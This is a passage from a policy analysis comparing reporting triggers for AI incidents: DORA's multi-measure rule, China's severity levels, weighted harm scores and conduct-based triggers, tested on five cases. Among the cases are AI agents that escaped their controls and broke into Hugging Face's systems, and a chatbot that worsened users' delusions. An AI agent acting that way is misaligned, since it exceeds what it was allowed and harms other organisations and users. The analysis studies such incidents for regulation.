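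The yearly number of referrals would also rise if an operator gained users or began showing a helpline number after every sad message. To make the figures comparable, California would need to set a common definition of a referral and collect each operator's number of active users and an estimate of how many cases its detector misses. Operators could produce that estimate by having clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations with names removed. Suicidal conversations are so rare that a simple random sample would have to be very large, so the clinicians should read more of the conversations that came close to being flagged and weight the results to correct for this.

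## Graded and severity-weighted triggers, tested on the same AI incidents

A reporting law can use triggers other than a single number or an adjective such as "serious". It can require a report when enough of several measures are high, as the EU does for IT failures at financial firms. It can sort incidents into levels, as China does for cybersecurity incidents. It can also give each kind of harm a weight and add up the points. No AI law appears to use a weighted sum, but an example with invented weights shows how one would work.

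### Six measures for IT failures at financial firms

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to report every "major" IT incident. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines the term. To count as major, an incident must first affect critical services, such as systems that support an important function or a service that requires a licence. If it does, the firm checks six measures.

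| Measure | Threshold (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| Clients, other financial firms and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of the financial firms involved in the service; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; any client or financial firm identified as especially relevant |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; a likely loss of clients that matters to the business |
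| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a system that supports a critical function |
| Countries | An impact in at least two EU member states |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements; a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

The incident is major if it meets at least two measures. A malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses is enough by itself, because the damage may not be known at first. In effect, each measure is worth one point, such an intrusion is worth two, and the threshold is two points.

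The client measure combines a percentage with a fixed number so it works for firms of different sizes. A bank with 3,000 clients meets it when an outage affects 301 of them, and a bank with 10 million clients meets it when an outage affects 100,001.

Percentage thresholds also make it harder for a vendor's failure to go unreported when it is spread over many customers. If a shared payment system fails for three hours at 40 small banks, each bank measures the affected clients as a share of its own total, so all 40 probably have to report. With a fixed number as the threshold, all 40 could fall below it.

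A rule that counts thresholds instead of amounts can miss an incident that does far more harm than one it classifies as major. Suppose an outage at a bank with a million clients affects 90,000 of them for 110 minutes and costs €90,000, all in one country and without press coverage or complaints. It may meet none of the six measures. Another outage that lasts 125 minutes and affects a few clients in two countries meets two measures and is major.

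A firm must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit discourages firms from delaying the classification. If a firm can't count the clients affected, it must estimate the number from a comparable period.

### Repeated incidents with the same cause

DORA also counts incidents that are too small to qualify individually as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Firms must check for such repeats every month, although the smallest firms are exempt.

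Suppose a faulty component disrupts card payments at a bank with two million clients in January, March and May. Each failure affects 40,000 different clients and costs €40,000, so none meets the client or cost threshold. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, which meets both. If the failures came in January, May and September, no six-month period would contain more than two of them, so the highest totals would be 80,000 clients and €80,000, and the bank would not have to report.

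The word "apparent" means a firm can't put off grouping incidents until its investigation is complete. But the rule doesn't specify how broad a cause can be, or whether a client affected three times counts once or three times.

AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), a position paper from a lobby group for large banks, calls on the EU to abolish the rule for repeated incidents. It argues that a cause such as "change management" can cover anything from a faulty control to an employee's mistake, and that the rule makes very minor incidents reportable. The complaint about broad causes is fair, but a narrower definition would address it. Abolishing the rule would recreate the gap that NIOSH criticised in OSHA's old threshold for workplace injuries. The published statistics don't show how many reports the rule has produced, so its burden is hard to judge.

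### What the first year of reports showed

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the ESAs, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. Most incidents qualified as major because of how long they lasted or their effect on clients, other financial firms or transactions. Yet almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients. About half cost less than €1,000, and firms left the cost blank for another 15%.

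The ESAs suggest that firms detected incidents early and contained them. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026), the banks' reply to these findings, argues instead that the criteria are "only loosely aligned with actual impact". Both explanations are plausible, since a three-hour outage that affected nobody may have been well contained or trivial from the start. Supervisors could judge the criteria better if they also had a sample of incidents just below the thresholds.

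The cost figures are weak evidence that the incidents did little harm. Under official guidance, staff time spent on an incident counts as a cost, so firms that reported no costs may have misunderstood the rule. AFME says the costs are hard to isolate and that some national authorities requested reports when an incident met only the cost measure. Costs are a problem in any reporting trigger, because the company has to decide whether to report before most of the bills arrive.

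AFME wants to drop the downtime and cost measures and raise the country measure from two member states to three. About a third of the 1,056 cross-border incidents affected only one or two member states, so roughly 350 reports could stop meeting the country measure, though many might still qualify on other grounds. AFME's members would benefit from the change, but they reasonably argue that a bank with branches in several countries meets this measure too easily.

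This problem would be worse for AI. Almost any fault in a chatbot with users around the world would meet the country measure, and a fault that took more than a day to fix would also meet the duration measure. The developer would then have to report it even if the harm was slight. An AI law modelled on DORA would need to replace at least one of these measures.

The number of reports also overstates the number of separate failures, because each affected firm must report for itself, although a vendor may sometimes file one report for all of them. According to the ESAs, one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports. These duplicates complicate the statistics, but merging them is easier than finding missing reports.

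### China's severity levels

China's incident-reporting measures took effect in November 2025. They sort cybersecurity incidents into four levels, and operators of networks in China must report incidents in the top three. The table gives some of the cut-offs from AnJie Broad Law Firm's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025), with level names from Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

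| Measure | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | ¥5 million | ¥20 million | ¥100 million |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| People whose utilities or transport are affected | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Views of harmful content on certain official or news sites | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

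Reaching one cut-off is normally enough, whereas DORA usually requires two. Some incidents qualify without reaching any numeric cut-off. According to Mayer Brown, a leak of "important data", an official category of sensitive data, is always rated at least "relatively major", and a leak of "core data", an even more sensitive category, is always rated at least "major".

The level mainly determines how quickly the report moves up through the government. Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, as translated into English by China Law Library, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report any incident in the top three levels, and most other companies have four hours. If the incident is in the top two levels, the authority that receives the report must pass it to national authorities within 30 minutes or an hour. A company that mistakes a particularly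 major incident for a major one therefore still alerts the right people. Underrating an incident at the lowest reportable level is more serious, because the company may not report it at all.

The cut-offs for personal information are so high that a leak affecting 900,000 people could fall below them, although China's personal information law imposes a separate duty to notify the authorities. In *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, considers it unlikely that Japanese companies in China will have a reportable incident, because they hold limited amounts of personal information.

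The measures cover harm to networks, information systems and data from almost any cause, so an AI agent that shut down a power grid's computers could cause a reportable incident. A chatbot that worsened a user's delusions would not, because it wouldn't harm any network, system or data. The cut-offs for views are still an interesting precedent, because they measure how far harmful content has spread without requiring anyone to identify the people it hurt.

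### Severity scales for AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues score AI incidents on a similar scale of five levels, where level 4 is severe and level 5 is catastrophic. They score each category of harm separately, using a classification linked to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks.

As with DORA's measures, an incident can come close to the required level 4 in several categories without reaching it in any. This happened with the Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots. Gomez and colleagues attribute this partly to the descriptions of the levels, which don't fit harms such as emotional dependence or a loss of dignity.

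A rule for combining scores would have to specify how much worse each level is than the one below. If the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, two level-3 harms total 6 points, more than one level-5 catastrophe. If each level is worth ten times the one below, it takes ten level-3 harms to equal one level-4 harm, and if each is worth three times the one below, it takes three. The choice of weights could by itself determine whether the Grok and chatbot cases qualify, and no measurement can settle which weights are right.

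Gomez and colleagues also suggest raising the severity when the victims are especially vulnerable, for example when a deepfake shows a child or a chatbot reinforces the delusions of someone who already has psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but this information isn't used in severity scores. It would also help little with deepfakes, because the person shown usually isn't the user.

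### A weighted sum with example weights

A weighted sum avoids separate cut-offs by giving every kind of harm a number of points. Suppose a law requires a report when harms with the same cause reach 100 points within six months, using these invented weights:

| Harm | Points |
|---|---|
| A death | 100 |
| A serious injury | 20 |
| Unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems | 50 |
| Each $10,000 of damage | 1 |
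| A qualified applicant rejected because of unlawful bias | 0.5 |
| A sexual image of a real person made without consent | 0.1 |

One death, five serious injuries, or a break-in that caused $500,000 of damage would require a report. So would an incident that caused three serious injuries and $400,000 of damage, even though it would meet neither of two separate limits of five injuries and $1 million.

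The next table changes one weight at a time.

| Incident | Original score | Changed weight | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical model seriously injures four people | 80, no report | Serious injury, from 20 to 25 | 100, report |
| An agent breaks into one company and causes $300,000 of damage | 80, no report | Unauthorised entry, from 50 to 70 | 100, report |
| A biased hiring model wrongly rejects 300 qualified women | 150, report | Rejected applicant, from 0.5 to 0.3 | 90, no report |
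| Users make 6,700 sexual deepfakes in an hour | 670, report | Sexual image, from 0.1 to 0.02 | 134, report |

Three of the four results change. Legislators could reasonably disagree about whether a lost job opportunity should count for 0.3 or 0.5 points, yet that choice determines whether the hiring case is reported. The deepfake case is much less sensitive to its weight. Even if that weight fell by 80%, a single hour of images would still be enough to trigger a report.

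For any incident, the weight at which the result changes is

w* = (T − R) / n

Here T is the threshold, R is the score from all other harms, and n is the number of harms whose weight is in question. For the hiring model, w* is 100 / 300, or about 0.33 points per applicant. For the deepfakes, it is 100 / 6,700, or about 0.015 points per image. A legislator who is confident that the right weight is well above or below w* doesn't need to know the exact weight. If w* falls within the range that reasonable people would choose, whether the incident must be reported depends on a value judgement.

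### Five incidents under six designs

The following test uses three real cases from earlier sections: the Hugging Face break-in, the Grok deepfakes and the signs of mental illness among ChatGPT users. It also uses two invented cases. In the first, a driverless taxi from a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year kills a pedestrian. The second is the hiring model from the previous section, which rejected 300 more qualified women than qualified men, a difference assumed to be due to bias.

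The six designs are:

- a plain count, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident;
- several measures, which follows DORA but counts users instead of clients, includes countries outside the EU, and treats any unauthorised intrusion as enough by itself;
- a weighted sum, with the original example weights;
- a risk score, which uses the aviation scheme's values and requires a report at 5,000 or more;
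- a conduct trigger, which uses the US federal definition of a control incident;
- a rate-change trigger, which requires a report when a harm becomes clearly more frequent than its baseline.

| Design | Hugging Face break-in | Fatal driverless crash | Sexual deepfakes | Biased hiring model | Chatbot mental-health harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Not reportable: no known casualties | Not reportable: one death | Not reportable: images are not casualties | Not reportable: no casualties | Undecidable: nobody knows how many deaths the chatbot caused |
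| Several measures | Reportable: an intrusion is enough | Reportable: press coverage and probable costs above €100,000 | Reportable: press coverage and more than 24 hours | Not reportable: meets only the duration measure | Undecidable: long-lasting and worldwide, but with no distinct incident |
| Weighted sum | Undecidable: 50 points plus an unknown amount of damage | Reportable: 100 points | Reportable: 670 points in the peak hour | Reportable: 150 points | Undecidable: number of people harmed is unknown |
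| Risk score | Undecidable: no agreed worst outcome or safety barriers | Reportable: a value of 10,000 | Not reportable: the scale covers only deaths and injuries | Not reportable: the scale covers only deaths and injuries | Undecidable: nobody can tell how close each conversation came to a death |
| Conduct | Reportable: agents escaped their controls | Not reportable: a driving error | Not reportable: users asked for the images | Not reportable: the model stayed within its task | Not reportable: the chatbot stayed within its controls |
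| Rate change | Undecidable: no baseline for break-ins | Not reportable: one death is about what human drivers would cause | Reportable: a sharp rise, if xAI tracks such images | Not reportable: biased from the start | Undecidable: no agreed baseline |

The plain count doesn't clearly require a report in any of the five cases. Lowering its threshold from more than 50 casualties to one would add only the crash. The break-in, the deepfakes and the hiring model caused no deaths or serious injuries, so whether they are reported depends far more on what the rule counts than on where it sets the threshold.

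The several-measures rule requires the operator to report the crash because of the publicity and likely compensation, not because of the death, which isn't one of DORA's measures. If the crash received no press coverage and led to no complaints, it might not qualify. Someone adapting the rule to AI would have to add a measure for deaths and injuries.

Under the rate-change trigger, whether the crash is reportable depends on how many miles the fleet has driven. One death in 100 million miles is close to the rate for human drivers and would not be alarming. At that rate, a fleet that had driven only one million miles would have about a 1% chance of a death, so the same crash would probably be reportable.

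The risk score works for the crash because everyone can see what happened. For the Hugging Face break-in, an analyst who thought the worst likely result was an injury could give a risk score of at most 1,000. Another might imagine agents tampering with a widely used medical model and killing more than 100 people. If that analyst gave the break-in a barrier score of 2, its risk score would be 10,000. AI lacks the decades of accidents that aviation analysts can use to make these judgments.

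These cases differ most in who can see the harm. The break-in left traces in OpenAI's logs, and xAI could count the images its model made. A fatal crash is obvious to the police, but the hiring bias appears only when someone compares groups of applicants. Nobody has a reliable count of the people whose mental health a chatbot has damaged, so no design definitely classifies that case as reportable.

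The weighted sum and the conduct trigger together would cover four of the five cases. The weighted sum does well partly because its weights were chosen with these incidents in mind. A legislator who set the weights before image generators became common might have given deepfakes none. The five selected cases show what information each design needs, but not how often it would work in general.

Eight of the 30 results are undecidable. A company would still have to decide whether to report those cases, and might lack the information it needs. OpenAI couldn't calculate the full weighted sum for the break-in without asking Hugging Face how much damage it had suffered. A law could require a preliminary report whenever a company can't rule out that an incident has reached the threshold.

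### Unlike harms and hidden judgements

Under the example weights, $1 million of damage counts as much as a death, a comparison many people would find offensive. A death and a biased hiring decision have no natural common unit, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that severity scores treat "qualitatively different harms as comparable on a shared scale".

Existing laws already make such comparisons implicitly. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion equate one casualty with about $20 million. DORA's thresholds of 100,000 clients and €100,000 equate one client with €1. China's thresholds equate one person's leaked information with ¥5 at the lowest reportable level, ¥2 at the next and ¥1 at the highest. Probably no one intended a person's information to count for less in a larger leak.

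Unlike a weighted sum, separate thresholds don't let property damage make up for a missing casualty. A law could keep that separation by adding deaths and injuries together but testing monetary damage and discrimination separately. But it would then miss incidents that do moderate harm of several kinds, which was the problem with the Grok and chatbot scores.

The stakes are also lower than the comparison makes them seem, because the weights would determine only whether a company has to write a report, not what compensation a victim should receive. If $1 million of damage and one death both deserve an official's attention, they can share a threshold without being equally bad. This reply is less convincing if a regulator later uses the same scores to decide which cases to investigate or how large a fine should be.

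A related objection is that numbers make a political choice look technical. Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds favour harms that are easy to quantify, such as deaths and property damage, over harms that are diffuse or fall mainly on marginalised groups. The example weights, for instance, have no entry for emotional dependence because it is hard to define a unit of it.

But published weights can make a judgement easier to challenge. A women's organisation could argue that 0.1 points for a sexual deepfake is too low and propose another number. SB 53's figure of 50 is harder to challenge because legislators never explained how they chose it. Elected officials should set the weights after public consultation, publish their reasons, and revise the list when new harms appear. They should also test a range of weights on past incidents so people can see which results depend on the choice of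 weights.

### How companies could manipulate a score

A weighted sum lets a company lower its score through many small decisions. Suppose an incident's true score is 108, from four serious injuries and $280,000 of damage. If the company classifies one injury as minor, the score falls to 88 and no report is due. It could also leave staff time out of the damage estimate, although that alone might not be enough. Each choice might look defensible, and a regulator that never receives a report would see none of them.

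DORA's rule can be manipulated too, because an incident that meets exactly two measures stops being major if the firm successfully disputes one. AFME notes that it isn't clear whether social media posts count as media coverage. A plain count uses fewer criteria, though it still leaves some room for judgement.

Manipulation would be easier to detect if companies had to record every score above, say, 50 points. A regulator could look for scores bunched just below 100 and inspect a random sample of the calculations. Large banks already need staff around the clock to classify incidents, according to AFME, so a small AI company might struggle with a complicated formula. A short list of weights and a simple form would help.

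A law can also make some events reportable whatever their score. DORA does this for malicious intrusions, and China does it for leaks of core data. An AI law could do the same for any death and for any agent that enters another organisation's systems without permission. The weighted sum would then matter mainly for less severe harms that accumulate, and a company could not avoid reporting a break-in by lowering its estimate of the damage.

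Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a reporting trigger that uses no weights. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" with evidence that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. The developer might claim, for example, that the model can't help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours.

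This trigger can apply to a near miss as readily as to a disaster, and it doesn't require comparing deaths with dollars. But a developer could make its claims so vague that little would weaken them, so an independent reviewer would have to check the document first. Ortega limits the proposal to national security threats from publicly released models, so it would leave out the crash, the deepfakes and the hiring model. It also wouldn't cover a break-in by agents during internal testing unless the government extended it to unreleased models.
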